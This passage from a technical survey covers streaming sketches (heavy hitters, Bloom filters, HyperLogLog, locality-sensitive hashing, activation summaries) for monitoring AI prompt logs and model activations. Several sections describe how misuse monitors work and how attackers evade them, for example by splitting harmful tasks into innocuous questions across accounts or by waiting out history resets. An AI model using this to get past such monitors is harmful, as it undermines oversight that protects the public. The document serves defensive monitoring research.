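Each round of subtraction cancels k + 1 records, one in each counter and the new arrival. A stream of N records allows at most N/(k + 1) rounds, so no estimate is too low by more than that. With a million counters and a billion records, this bound is just under 1,000, about the same as for the 109 MB Count-Min sketch, but the counters take 16 MB if each stores an eight-byte hash value and an eight-byte count. The bound also holds for every key at once, unless two keys share a hash value, which is unlikely. Because the method makes no random choices,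 the bound holds even for hostile input, as a later section explains.

SpaceSaving differs from Misra-Gries only when a new key arrives and all k counters are in use. It then reassigns the smallest counter to the new key and adds 1 to its existing value. Every arrival adds exactly 1 to the sum of the counters, so they add up to N and the smallest is at most N/k. An estimate is too high by no more than the value the counter had when it was reassigned, and therefore by at most N/k. Anderson and colleagues report an earlier proof that the two methods are almost the same, since the estimates of SpaceSaving with k + 1 counters can be derived from a Misra-Gries summary with k.

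These bounds overstate the error when a few keys account for most of the records. Berinde, Cormode and colleagues prove in *Space-optimal Heavy Hitters with Strong Error Bounds* that Misra-Gries with k counters has an error of at most R/(k + 1 − j), where R is the number of records left after removing the j most frequent keys. If 1,000 distinct tool calls account for 90% of a billion records, the error bound for a million counters falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

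Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou compared the methods on 10 million packets of web traffic, a day's worth from a backbone router, looking for items above thresholds between 0.01% and 1% of the stream. SpaceSaving found all of these items and returned no false positives, using 400 to 700 KB of memory at the lowest threshold. The fastest sketch was five to ten times slower than the fastest method that stores keys, and the smallest sketch used three times as much memory as the largest key-storing method. Misra-Gries returned many false positives at their settings, which allowed an error as large as the threshold.

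Anderson and colleagues built a version of Misra-Gries for DataSketches, an open-source library that Yahoo and several other companies use in production. They mainly wanted to make weighted updates fast. A few large weights can fill all the counters, after which every new key with a small weight may force the program to go through all of them. Their version takes the median of a random sample of 1,024 counters and subtracts it from every counter. This frees about half of the counters at once, so the program rarely has to go through them all.

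The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. The error is at most N/(0.33k), except with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and each counter takes 24 bytes, including hash table overhead. To guarantee an error of at most 1,000 in a billion records, the library needs about 3.1 million counters and 75 MB, which is much closer than 16 MB to what Count-Min needs. The library also returns an upper and a lower bound for each key, so a monitor can wait to raise an alarm until the lower bound is above the threshold.

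| Summary | Memory for an error of at most 1,000 in a billion records | Direction of error | Handles deletions | Lists frequent keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 12 GB if all keys differ | None | Yes | Yes |
| Count-Min | 109 MB (99% for each key) | Too high | Yes | With extra structures |
| Count Sketch | Depends on the L2 norm | Either way | Yes | With extra structures |
| Misra-Gries | 16 MB plus overhead | Too low | No | Yes |
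| SpaceSaving | 16 MB plus overhead | Too high | No | Yes |
| DataSketches version of Misra-Gries | 75 MB | Between two known bounds | No | Yes |

For an append-only log, SpaceSaving or Misra-Gries is usually the best choice. Reviewers who want to see the prompts need the text as well as the hashes, so the program should store each frequent prompt or a pointer to its location in the log.

Linear sketches handle deletions better than Misra-Gries summaries do. An operator can keep one Misra-Gries summary of the additions and another of the deletions, but Anderson and colleagues note that the error then grows with the total number of additions and deletions. Suppose a program records a billion calls a day and keeps a thirty-day window. After a year it has added 365 billion records and deleted 335 billion, so the error bound is about 23 times as large as it would be for the 30 billion records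 in the window alone.

### Has this prompt occurred before?

A Bloom filter checks whether a key has already been inserted, using an array of m bits, all zero at first, and k hash functions. To insert a key, the program hashes it with each function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. It treats a key as present if all k of its bits are 1. It therefore never misses an inserted key, but it wrongly reports a new key as present when other keys have already set all k of its bits.

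After n insertions, a given bit is still 0 with probability about e^(−kn/m), so a new key passes with probability about (1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ. With more hash functions, more bits must already be 1 for a new key to pass, but the array also fills faster. Musco (2024), in the university algorithms course *COMPSCI 514*, gives the best choice as k = ln 2 · m/n. Half of the bits are then 1, and the false-positive rate is 2⁻ᵏ. In his example, a 1 GB filter for a billion items has a false-positive rate of 2.1%.

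Solving for m gives 1.44·log₂(1/p) bits per item for a false-positive rate of p. A billion prompts at a false-positive rate of one in a million need 28.8 bits each, or 3.6 GB, and about 20 hash functions. The theoretical minimum for a fixed set is 2.5 GB. The operator has to estimate the number of prompts in advance. If two billion arrive instead, the false-positive rate rises to about one in 300.

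A filter can also reduce the memory needed to count rare keys, for which Count-Min was too large. Suppose a log contains a billion different keys and 5% of them occur more than once. The program checks each arrival against a 1.2 GB Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the filter reports that the key is new, the program inserts it into the filter. Otherwise, the program adds 1 to the key's entry in an exact table. The table holds the 50 million repeated keys and at most about 10 million false positives, and takes about 0.7 GB. Adding 1 to each entry for the first occurrence gives a count that is at most one too high. The total is 1.9 GB instead of 12 GB, but the saving disappears if most keys repeat.

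### How many accounts sent the same prompt?

HyperLogLog, the previous section's method for counting different users, has a standard error of 1.04/√m, where m is now the number of buckets. With 16,384 buckets, the error is 0.8%. Each bucket needs six bits, so the sketch takes up 12 KB. (ExDataSketch lists 16 KB for the same accuracy, which matches one byte per bucket.) About a third of estimates miss by more than the standard error. With five million users, 0.8% is 40,000, so a monitor watching this total could not detect an attacker who opened 500 accounts.

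The number of accounts that send a prompt is more revealing than the number of times it occurs. A prompt that occurs 10,000 times may come from one faulty script or from 10,000 accounts acting together, and the count is the same in both cases. Finding prompts sent by many different accounts is an example of what Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou call the distinct heavy hitters problem, and they mention its use in detecting network scans. The usual solution combines a method for finding frequent items with one for counting distinct items.

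To count the distinct accounts that sent each prompt, a program can replace every counter in a Count-Min sketch with a small HyperLogLog. When a record arrives, the program uses the prompt to find a position in each of the five rows and inserts the account identifier into the HyperLogLog there. Its estimate for a prompt is the smallest of the five results. With 12 KB for each of the 13.6 million positions, the sketch would need 167 GB. With 64 buckets, or 48 bytes, per position, it needs 652 MB, but each HyperLogLog has a standard error of 13%. The smallest of five noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so the sketch loses Count-Min's guarantee that estimates are never below the true value.

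Another design puts a Bloom filter in front of SpaceSaving. The program combines the prompt and the account into one key and checks whether this pair has occurred before. It passes the prompt to SpaceSaving only if the pair is new, so SpaceSaving's counts approximate the number of different accounts that sent each prompt. For a billion pairs, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% takes 1.2 GB and misses at most about 1% of accounts on average. A million SpaceSaving counters add 16 MB and an overcount of up to 1,000. This design gives more accurate results for widely shared prompts, but its memory grows with the number of pairs.

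### Combining summaries from many servers

A program can merge linear sketches such as Count-Min and Count Sketch by adding their counters. It merges Bloom filters by setting each bit that is 1 in any of them, and HyperLogLog sketches by keeping the largest value in each bucket. An account that uses several servers counts once in the merged HyperLogLog. The design with a Bloom filter and SpaceSaving would count the account once per server, unless the operator sends all records with the same prompt to the same machine.

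Misra-Gries summaries are harder to merge. Berinde and colleagues proposed treating every counter as a weighted update to one new summary, but their analysis allowed the error bound to triple. Anderson and colleagues feed the counters of one summary directly into the other and prove a tighter bound, which lets the program merge summaries in any order. Their example is a company that keeps a summary for every hour and region over several years and merges the relevant ones when an analyst asks a question.

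Servers don't always need to keep their own sketches for their counts to be merged. If a thousand servers share a billion tool calls a day, each handles a million. An exact table of a million keys takes 12 MB plus overhead, while the Count-Min sketch takes 109 MB regardless of how many calls it has counted. The servers use less memory and send less data if they send exact tables and a central machine builds the sketch.

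Commercial monitoring tools also rely on merging. In the abstract of a conference talk, Herman (2023) presents whylogs, an open-source library from WhyLabs that uses approximate statistics to monitor data from generative AI. She stresses that these statistics must be mergeable but reports no measurements.

### Recent records only

Monitoring usually focuses on recent traffic. The easiest way to cover the last 24 hours is to keep one sketch per hour and add up 24 of them, which takes 2.6 GB with the full-size Count-Min sketch. The window moves in steps of an hour, so it may include up to an hour too much or too little.

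Decay gradually reduces the weight of older records. With a half-life of one day, a call made a day ago counts half as much as one made now. The program can give a record that arrives on day t a weight of 2ᵗ and divide every estimate by the current weight, so it only has to rescale the counters occasionally, before they overflow. At a billion calls a day, the decayed total settles at 1.44 billion, so an ε of 10⁻⁶ allows an overcount of 1,440. Decay needs only one sketch, but that sketch can't give counts for a particular day.

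An exponential histogram supports windows of many lengths. It divides the stream into buckets that each cover a stretch of time, with smaller buckets for more recent records. When there are too many buckets of one size, the program merges two into one of twice the size. Only the oldest bucket can extend past the start of the window, and the merging rule keeps it small relative to the others combined. At a typical setting, about 400 buckets cover a million records, and the oldest holds at most about 4% as many records as the rest.

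*Approximation-First Timeseries Monitoring Query At Scale* (Zhu, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2025) describes PromSketch, which extends Prometheus and VictoriaMetrics, two widely used open-source monitoring systems. PromSketch keeps a sketch in each bucket, except for small buckets, which hold exact counts because these take less memory than a sketch. A Prometheus rule that checks the last ten minutes once a minute rereads nine of those minutes each time, whereas PromSketch merges the sketches of the relevant buckets. It uses several layers of Count Sketches to count distinct items, find frequent items and estimate entropy (a measure of how evenly a stream is spread over its items).

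Zhu and colleagues tested PromSketch on network traffic, power readings, data from a Google computing cluster and synthetic streams, but not on AI logs. The source addresses in the network traffic are the closest equivalent to user accounts. Counting distinct addresses in three windows across 10,000 time series took 1,688 seconds with Prometheus alone and 29 seconds with PromSketch added. For VictoriaMetrics, the time fell from 31.5 seconds to 2. Average errors were at most 5%. Memory use fell less, from 15.3 MB to between 3.7 and 6.5 MB for a window of a million records. With all of its methods running, PromSketch also reduced the maximum rate of data intake by a factor of 3.1 for Prometheus and 7.2 for VictoriaMetrics.

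The paper's headline 400-fold reduction in query costs is based on list prices for a cluster of 1,000 machines, where the cost of processing queries in Prometheus falls from $11,520 to $28.60 a month. Taking in the data still costs about $9,200 a month, so the total bill falls by only 55%. The Prometheus estimate also leaves out the server that would hold the sketches, which costs up to $1,833 a month in the VictoriaMetrics estimate.

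PromSketch is most accurate for windows that end now. For an earlier interval, the error bound depends on all the records since the interval began, because older buckets are larger. For quantiles such as the median, Zhu and colleagues bound the part of the error due to the buckets by 2ε·A/B, where ε is the histogram's error setting, A is the number of records since the interval began and B is the number within it. Their speed tests used an ε of 0.02. With that setting and steady traffic, the bound for a one-hour interval that began twenty hours ago is 0.8, which would allow almost any value to pass as the median. Actual errors may be much smaller, but an operator who expects questions about particular past hours should keep hourly sketches.

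## Finding near-duplicate text and similar activations

The counting methods above count only identical keys together, so ten wordings of the same request add 1 to ten different counts. To group these wordings, a program needs a hash function that often gives similar items the same value.

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses hash functions that are more likely to give two items the same value, or make them "collide", if the items are similar. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) defines a family of these functions with a distance r, a factor c above 1 and two probabilities, p₁ and p₂. When a program draws a function at random from the family, two items collide with probability at least p₁ if they are no more than r apart, and at most p₂ if they are cr or more apart. The family is useful only if p₁ is larger than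 p₂.

In a simple example, the items are strings of d bits and the hash function returns the bit at one random position. Two strings that differ in r positions get the same hash value with probability 1 − r/d. For strings of 100 bits, this probability is 95% if they differ in 5 positions and 50% if they differ in 50.

### MinHash for lightly edited text

MinHash compares texts by the word sequences they share. The questions "how do I reset my router password" and "how do I reset my modem password" each contain five three-word sequences. They share three of these and have seven distinct sequences between them. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts, here 3/7, or about 0.43.

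The program applies an ordinary hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest value. Each of the seven distinct sequences in the two questions is equally likely to have the smallest value overall. The questions get the same minimum exactly when that sequence is one of the three they share, so they collide with probability 3/7. In general, the collision probability equals the Jaccard similarity.

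This works well for long prompts with small edits. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 200-word jailbreak, the two versions share 195 of 201 three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.97. But "what's the way to change the login on my wifi box" shares no three-word sequence with either of the questions above, so MinHash can't match it to them. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from a dataset of prompts, but its misuse detector needed a different method to compare meanings.

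### Random hyperplanes for embeddings and activations

To catch paraphrases, the program can convert each text into an embedding x and hash the embedding. It draws a vector w of random numbers from a normal distribution and computes the dot product of w and x. The hash value is 1 if the dot product is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector w defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the hash value indicates which side of it x is on.

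Two vectors at an angle θ (in radians) collide with probability 1 − θ/π. The hyperplane cuts the plane containing both vectors along a line with a random direction. The vectors collide unless this line falls within the angle between them, which happens for a fraction θ/π of all directions. The collision probability therefore falls from 1 for vectors that point the same way to 1/2 for perpendicular vectors.

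People usually measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees and a collision probability of 89.9%, while a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees and a probability of 66.7%. The collision probability depends only on the angle, so changing the hyperplanes can't compensate for an embedding model that places two paraphrases far apart.

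The same method works on activations, but the angles between them can mislead. Suppose that two activations are perpendicular apart from a component that all activations share, and that this component is three times as long as the rest of each vector. Their cosine is then 9/10, although they have nothing specific in common. Subtracting the average activation before hashing removes this effect. (TOPLOC, which a later section describes, uses fingerprints of activations for another purpose, to check which model produced an output.)

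### Joining hashes and adding tables

A single hyperplane barely separates similar from dissimilar vectors, since the collision probability is 89.9% at a cosine of 0.95 and still 66.7% at a cosine of 0.5. The standard solution is to join k hash values into one longer value. Two vectors then collide only if they agree on all k, which happens with probability pᵏ, where p is the collision probability for one hyperplane. With k = 16, the probabilities fall to 18% and 0.15%, which raises the ratio between them from 1.3 to 119.

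But the program now misses 82% of the similar pairs. It therefore builds L hash tables, each with its own k hyperplanes, and stores every vector in all of them. For a new vector, it looks up the matching bucket in each table and treats everything it finds there as a candidate. A pair shares a bucket in at least one table with probability

1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᴸ.

With k = 16 and L = 20, the program has a 98% chance of finding a pair whose cosine similarity is 0.95. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 still has a 3% chance of colliding. If the program has kept the vectors, it can calculate the exact cosine for each candidate pair and discard dissimilar pairs, so these collisions add computing time but cause no false alarms.

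Searches may be slow. If a billion stored records all had a cosine of 0.5 with the new one, 3% of them, or 30 million, would be candidates. With embeddings of 384 four-byte numbers, the program would have to read 46 GB for every new prompt. Most records in a real log are probably less similar than that, but even if all billion were perpendicular to the new one, 0.03% would collide with it, giving about 305,000 candidates.

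Increasing k reduces the number of candidates but requires more tables to find the similar pairs. Kapralov and colleagues describe the usual choice of k for n stored items, which is log n/log(1/p₂), rounded up. Each table then returns at most one dissimilar item on average. For a billion records and a p₂ of 2/3, k is 52. The following figures assume that every stored record has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the new one, and that each pointer to a record takes four bytes.

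| k | L needed to find 98% of pairs at cosine 0.95 | Dissimilar candidates per new record | Memory for pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 30 million | 80 GB |
| 32 | 117 | 270,000 | 470 GB |
| 52 | 996 | 700 | 4 TB |

The number of tables grows in proportion to n^ρ, where ρ = log(1/p₁)/log(1/p₂), which is 0.26 in this example. Query time grows roughly as n^ρ and memory as n^(1+ρ) (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*). These guarantees apply to queries that do not depend on earlier answers. Later sections cover attackers who adapt their queries and indexes that withstand these attacks.

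The settings that suit embeddings may not suit MinHash. With k = 16 and L = 20, MinHash practically always matches the two versions of the 200-word jailbreak, but it matches the router and modem questions only 0.003% of the time. Short prompts need a smaller k or shorter word sequences.

### An LSH index does not save memory

An LSH index stores a pointer to every record in each of its L tables. It also needs the vectors themselves to check candidates, which adds 1.5 TB for a billion embeddings. In exchange, searches are faster because the program compares a new record with only some of the stored records.

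Storing only the hash values saves memory. With k = 16 and L = 20, the hash values for each vector take 320 bits, or 40 bytes, compared with 1,536 bytes for the embedding and 16 kilobytes for an activation of 8,192 two-byte numbers. The share of hash bits on which two vectors agree gives an estimate of the angle between them, with a standard error of about 3 degrees when the true angle is 18 degrees. Memory use still grows with every record.

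Danait, Das and Bhore (2025), in *Sublinear Sketches for Approximate Nearest Neighbor and Kernel Density Estimation*, prove that the memory needed to detect close neighbours can grow with the length of the stream. Suppose that n items arrive and that any item with close neighbours has about m of them. A program that reads the stream once and can then tell whether a new item has a close neighbour needs memory proportional to n/m bits in the worst case. To prove this, they choose n/m locations far apart and, for each one, place a cluster of m items either near it or elsewhere. Querying the program at any location reveals which choice they made, so its memory must encode n/m independent yes-or-no choices.

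This limit matters most for rare matches. If a prompt has only one earlier near-duplicate, m is 1 and the memory must grow in proportion to the log. A much smaller summary may be enough to catch an attacker who has sent 10,000 similar prompts. For example, an operator could keep a random sample of one in 1,000 records in an LSH index. The sample would include about ten of the attacker's prompts, and the chance of it missing all 10,000 is less than one in 20,000.

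Danait and colleagues analyse this kind of sampling, which works only if items have many neighbours. In a collection of a million image descriptors with 128 numbers each, they found that a typical query had 805 neighbours within the search radius. Among uniformly random vectors of the same length, a typical query had none. Whether prompts also have many neighbours will depend on the log and the embedding model.

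### Counting the items in each bucket

If the operator only wants to know how many similar items have arrived, the program can discard the items. Luo and Shrivastava (2017), in *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)*, replace each hash table with an array of counters. For each item, their program joins 15 hyperplane bits into a number between 0 and 32,767 and adds 1 to the counter with that number. It does this in 50 arrays, each with different hyperplanes. At two bytes per counter, the arrays take 3.3 MB regardless of how many items arrive.

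To score an item q, the program looks up its counter in each array and takes the average. A stored item x has added 1 to q's counter in any one array with probability p(x, q)¹⁵, where p(x, q) is the collision probability for a single hyperplane. The average score is therefore

Σ p(x, q)¹⁵,

summed over all stored items. An item identical to q adds 1 to the expected score, an item at a cosine of 0.95 adds 0.20, one at 0.5 adds 0.002, and a perpendicular one adds 0.00003. The result is a count in which similar items weigh more than dissimilar ones. Divided by the number of items, it is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of measuring how crowded the data is around a point. The kernel is the function that sets the weights, in this case p¹⁵.

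*Sub-linear RACE Sketches for Approximate Kernel Density Estimation on Streaming Data* (2019) introduced RACE, which extends this idea to other kernels. *Sub-linear Memory Sketches for Near Neighbor Search on Streaming Data* (2019) describes RACE as a Count-Min sketch with an LSH function in place of the ordinary hash function. RACE is meant to measure collisions between similar items, so the program averages the counters instead of taking the smallest. The program merges RACE sketches the same way as Count-Min sketches.

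*RACE Sketches for Kernel Density Estimation* (Coleman, 2020) recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows (the equivalent of ACE's arrays) with up to 5,000 counters each. Its rule of thumb is that the error in the density is about 1/√R for R rows, or 0.03 for 1,000 rows. On 350,000 web pages from a spam dataset, about 4 MB was enough to estimate the sum of the weights to within 1%. For 750,000 pixels of an aerial image and a kernel based on angles, a few kilobytes were enough.

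The relative error can be much larger where the data is sparse. According to a bound that Danait and colleagues cite, the standard error of the density is at most the average square root of the weights, divided by √R. If every stored item has a weight of 0.01, the density is 0.01, and with 1,000 rows the standard error is at most about 0.003. If every weight is 0.0001, the limit is about 0.0003, three times the density. Actual errors are often smaller, because the bound also covers the case where all stored items are identical. But a monitor that looks for unusual items needs these low estimates to be accurate.

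Danait and colleagues also adapted RACE to recent data by replacing each counter with an exponential histogram, the structure that PromSketch uses for time windows. They tested it on embeddings of about 80,000 news headlines, which are closer to prompts than most data in this field. The measured errors were well below the theoretical limit of 21%. However, they used a single hyperplane per row instead of joining several hash values, so even perpendicular vectors had a weight of 0.5. This made most densities high and easy to estimate, so the test provides little evidence about whether the sketch could pick out a small group of similar headlines.

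### Anomaly detection with ACE

Luo and Shrivastava used ACE to find anomalies, items that resemble little else in the data. They flagged every item whose score was more than one standard deviation below the average. They tested the method on sensor readings from a space shuttle, features of object photographs and simulated web traffic that included attacks.

| Dataset | Records | True anomalies | Flagged by ACE | Correctly flagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
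|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 34,987 | 879 | 6,763 | 273 | 4.0% |
| Object images | 50,000 | 1,508 | 7,216 | 340 | 4.7% |
| Web traffic | 596,853 | 1,055 | 22,160 | 406 | 1.8% |

On the web traffic, ACE found 38% of the anomalies, and its alarms were correct ten times as often as random ones would have been. On the other two datasets, its alarms were correct only about 1.6 times as often as random ones. Local Outlier Factor, the best-known competing method, found more anomalies with fewer false alarms on all three datasets, but on the web traffic it took 1,814 seconds, compared with 23 for ACE, and had to keep the full 165 MB of data in memory.

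Luo and Shrivastava consider the extra false alarms manageable because a slower method can check them afterwards. That requires keeping the flagged records, and there may be many. ACE wrongly flagged 3.7% of the normal web traffic. At that rate, a billion normal prompts a day would produce 37 million false alarms.

They also report that ACE was more accurate than a random sample, but they compared 50 arrays with only 50 sampled records, which favours ACE. The arrays take up 3.3 MB, enough to store almost 23,000 of the web traffic records at four bytes per number. ACE would still be faster, because it reads only 50 counters for each query.

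For an AI log, a rising score may be more useful than a low one. Suppose a billion prompts arrive each day, and 10,000 of them, all within one hour, have a cosine of 0.95 with the prompt the monitor is checking. These 10,000 add about 2,000 to its score, with a standard error of at most about 640. If all the other prompts are perpendicular to it, those prompts add 1,300 in an hour but 30,500 in a day, so the group is obvious in an hourly sketch and easy to overlook in a daily one. Less similar prompts on common topics raise the background, but subtracting the previous hour's sketch removes much of it.

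Hourly sketches for a year take 57 GB with four-byte counters, while the year's embeddings would take 561 TB. The operator could also replace each counter with the 48-byte HyperLogLog from the previous section to estimate how many accounts sent similar prompts, which would increase the size of each sketch to 79 MB. These figures are only arithmetic and don't account for how real embeddings cluster by topic and language.

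### Watching query streams for suspicious similarity

Similarity monitoring of this kind began with image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can submit thousands of slightly different versions and use its answers to find a change that works. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan et al., 2020) detects such attacks by comparing every query with earlier ones.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values of each query image and hashes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for some datasets. It keeps the 50 largest hash values as a fingerprint, much as MinHash keeps the smallest. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 values with an earlier one, Blacklight rejects the query. A secret random value in the hash function keeps attackers from predicting which parts of an image will enter the fingerprint. Li and colleagues decided against LSH because they thought that it would miss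 small differences between large images and that attackers could manipulate related hashing methods.

In tests on four datasets, Blacklight detected all instances of five types of attack, usually within seven queries, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The slowest type to detect took 19 to 48 queries. No attacker who kept going after rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector that compared embeddings caught less than 2% of the individual attack queries on one dataset, partly because it cleared its history after every detection to limit the computation needed for searching.

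Blacklight clears its history too, for example once a day. An attacker can therefore stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years. The stored fingerprints grow by up to 1.6 GB per million queries. This is about 1% of the size of the queried images if each has 150,528 values, but about half if each has 3,072.

Language models are a harder case. The attacks on image classifiers require near-identical queries, which ordinary users rarely send. But many innocent chatbot users send near-identical prompts because their applications use the same template. And people who want dangerous information can divide a task into questions that look harmless and have little in common. In an example from Sun and colleagues, someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money asks separately about overloaded circuits, outdated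 wiring and the thermal properties of electrical cords.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across independent conversations, and found that attacks split across conversations could still often evade it.

TwinGate, the detector by Sun and colleagues, works without account information. It passes each request through two encoders, small models that produce embeddings. The researchers trained one to place parts of the same malicious task close together even when their wording and topic differ. They left the other, an ordinary encoder, unchanged, and TwinGate uses it to avoid flagging harmless requests that merely share a topic with suspicious ones. Each encoder has its own in-memory database of past embeddings.

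The test data came from a collection of 3.62 million requests with more than 8,600 malicious tasks, and no test task had appeared in training. TwinGate detected more than 76% of the malicious tasks with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. When simulated attackers adapted to it, they succeeded 18% of the time. The results are promising for anonymous traffic, but at a billion requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce two million false alarms.

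TwinGate stores an embedding of each past request in both of its databases, so it is not a sketch. With 384 four-byte numbers per embedding, the two databases would take 3 TB for a billion requests. A counting sketch such as ACE could not simply replace them. An attack may consist of only three or four questions, and the lower bound by Danait and colleagues implies that no small summary can reliably find so few matches in an arbitrary stream. A sketch is better suited to campaigns with thousands of similar requests.

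Better memory would not solve the whole problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a service that can't tell for certain which accounts belong together. The service blocks innocent users if it groups too many requests and misses attacks split across accounts if it groups too few. The defence works well when harmless requests recur in familiar groups and attacks come from new ones. Without that difference, attackers who keep retrying will almost always succeed eventually if the service is allowed to block only a small share of harmless requests.

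## Summarising activations

LSH can show that two activations are similar, but an operator may also need to know what an activation contained, or how today's activations differ from last week's. An operator who cannot keep the full vectors can keep a shorter version of each activation, summarise the overall shape of many activations, or count which features were active. For one layer of the 80-layer model and a billion tokens, the shortened activations take terabytes of memory, while the feature counts take less than a megabyte.

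### A shorter version of each activation

Random projection shortens each activation by multiplying it by a random matrix. The program creates a matrix R with m rows and 8,192 columns, setting each entry to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. It then stores the m numbers in Rx instead of the activation x. Apart from the scaling, each number is the running sum Z from the AMS estimator, with the activation in place of the vector of counts.

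The dot product of Rx and Ry estimates the dot product of x and y. The estimate is right on average because, as with the AMS estimate, the unwanted terms have random signs and cancel. Its standard error is at most √((1 + c²)/m) times the product of the two vectors' lengths, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. When m is 1,024 and the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the standard error is about 3% of the product of their lengths.

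Stored projections let an operator apply a linear probe that did not exist when the activations arrived. Suppose an operator uses a matrix R to project activations and stores the results in March, and a researcher trains a probe for the same layer of the same model in June. The probe's score for an activation vector x is the dot product of x with a weight vector w. To estimate the scores, the operator computes Rw once and takes its dot product with each stored Rx. If labelled examples are available in projected form, the researcher can also train a probe on them. The best such probe fits the training examples at least as well as Rw does, because Rw is one of the probes that this training could find.

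A 3% error matters more when the signal is weak. Two unrelated random vectors of 8,192 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.011, positive or negative. Suppose that harmless activations are spread around the probe in this way, and that harmful ones have an average cosine of 0.05 with the same spread. If the operator sets the threshold so that one harmless activation in 1,000 exceeds it, the probe catches about 92% of the harmful ones using full activations, but only about 6% using projected activations, because the error hides most of the difference between the two groups. If the harmful activations had an average cosine of 0.3 instead, the probe would still catch practically all of them using projected activations.

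Averaging the scores over a conversation reduces the error only to the extent that the activations point in different directions, because the same matrix R applies to every token. Subtracting the average activation, as is done before hashing, is more useful because it shortens the vectors, and the error is proportional to their length. In the earlier example of a shared component, this reduces the error by a factor of about 3.2. The operator can do this after the projection by subtracting the projected average.

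Storage falls only by a factor of eight, from 16,384 bytes per activation to 2,048. Activations from all 80 layers still take 164 terabytes for a billion tokens, compared with 4 gigabytes for the text. The operator also cannot gain much more accuracy, because an error of 1% would require 10,000 numbers, more than the original activation contains.

Rounding is more accurate than random projection for the same storage. The program can rotate the activation at random, so that no number is unusually large, and then round each of the 8,192 numbers from sixteen bits to two, which also takes 2,048 bytes. In an idealised calculation, the error is about 0.4% of the product of the lengths, and the probe from the example catches about 88% of the harmful activations. Random projection is therefore hard to justify for storage alone, unless the operator needs vectors far shorter than 2,048 bytes.

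Random projection is more common for gradients, which have one number for each of the model's weights, showing how changing that weight would change the model's error. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, a Google DeepMind presentation, Schioppa warns that an ordinary random matrix is too large for gradients and proposes structured matrices that take far less memory. Activations are small enough to avoid this problem. At one bit per entry, a matrix for 8,192 numbers takes about a megabyte, and projecting all 80 layers adds about 1% to the model's computation.

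### The overall shape of many activations

An operator may want to know in which directions a model's activations vary most, whether those directions have changed since last week, and whether a new activation fits the pattern of earlier ones. The usual summary for answering these questions is the covariance matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of an activation's ith and jth numbers, after subtracting the average activation. For activations of 8,192 numbers, the matrix takes 268 MB at four bytes per entry.

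Frequent Directions approximates this matrix using much less memory. Liberty (2012), in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching*, derived it from the Misra-Gries method for frequent items, and Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, proved tighter error bounds. The program keeps a table B with ℓ rows, each as long as an activation. At least one row is always empty (all zeros) when a new activation arrives, and the program proceeds as follows:

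1. It writes the new activation into an empty row.
2. It replaces the rows with perpendicular ones that contain the same information about how much the data varies in each direction. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, produces these rows.
3. It subtracts the squared length of the shortest row from the squared length of every row. The shortest row becomes empty, and the others shrink.

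Step 3 corresponds to the step in Misra-Gries that subtracts 1 from every counter. Suppose the table has two rows and the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) arrive. They mostly point along the diagonal (1, 1). Step 2 replaces them with a row of length 3 along this diagonal and a row of length 1 perpendicular to it. Step 3 subtracts 1 from both squared lengths, 9 and 1, which leaves a single row, (2, 2), with squared length 8.

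To state the error, let the energy of a set of vectors in some direction be the sum of their squared dot products with a vector of length 1 in that direction. The two activations have an energy of 9 along the diagonal, and the sketch has 8. Perpendicular to the diagonal, the energies are 1 and 0. The sketch never overestimates the energy in any direction, and Ghashami and colleagues prove that it underestimates it by at most

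E/(ℓ − k),

where E is the total energy left after removing the k strongest directions. This holds for every k smaller than ℓ. With k = 1, the bound for the example is 1/(2 − 1) = 1, which is exactly the error.

In the proof, a shrinking step subtracts energy δ from each of ℓ perpendicular rows, so the sketch loses ℓδ in total but at most δ in any one direction. All the steps together cannot remove more energy than the stream contained, so the loss in any direction is at most 1/ℓ of the stream's total energy. Removing the k strongest directions from the calculation gives the tighter bound. As with Misra-Gries, the algorithm makes no random choices, so the bound holds for every input.

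With 200 rows, the sketch takes 6.6 MB. If the 100 strongest directions hold 90% of the energy, the sketch's error in any direction is at most 0.1% of the total energy. This is accurate enough for the main directions, but a direction chosen at random holds only about 0.012% on average, so the sketch may omit it entirely. The sketch can therefore miss a property that rarely affects activations.

A faster version uses 400 rows and runs steps 2 and 3 only when all of them are full. To merge sketches from different machines, the program stacks their rows in one table and shrinks it again. Ghashami and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve the same error bound with much less memory.

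Most operators could store the exact covariance matrix for a single layer. A sketch becomes useful when they need many summaries. Hourly covariance matrices for one layer take up 2.4 terabytes a year, compared with 57 gigabytes for hourly sketches. The exact matrix also requires about 67 million multiplications per token and layer, or half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry. The work for Frequent Directions is proportional to the size of the sketch, which has 1.6 million entries.

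### Testing whether an activation is unusual

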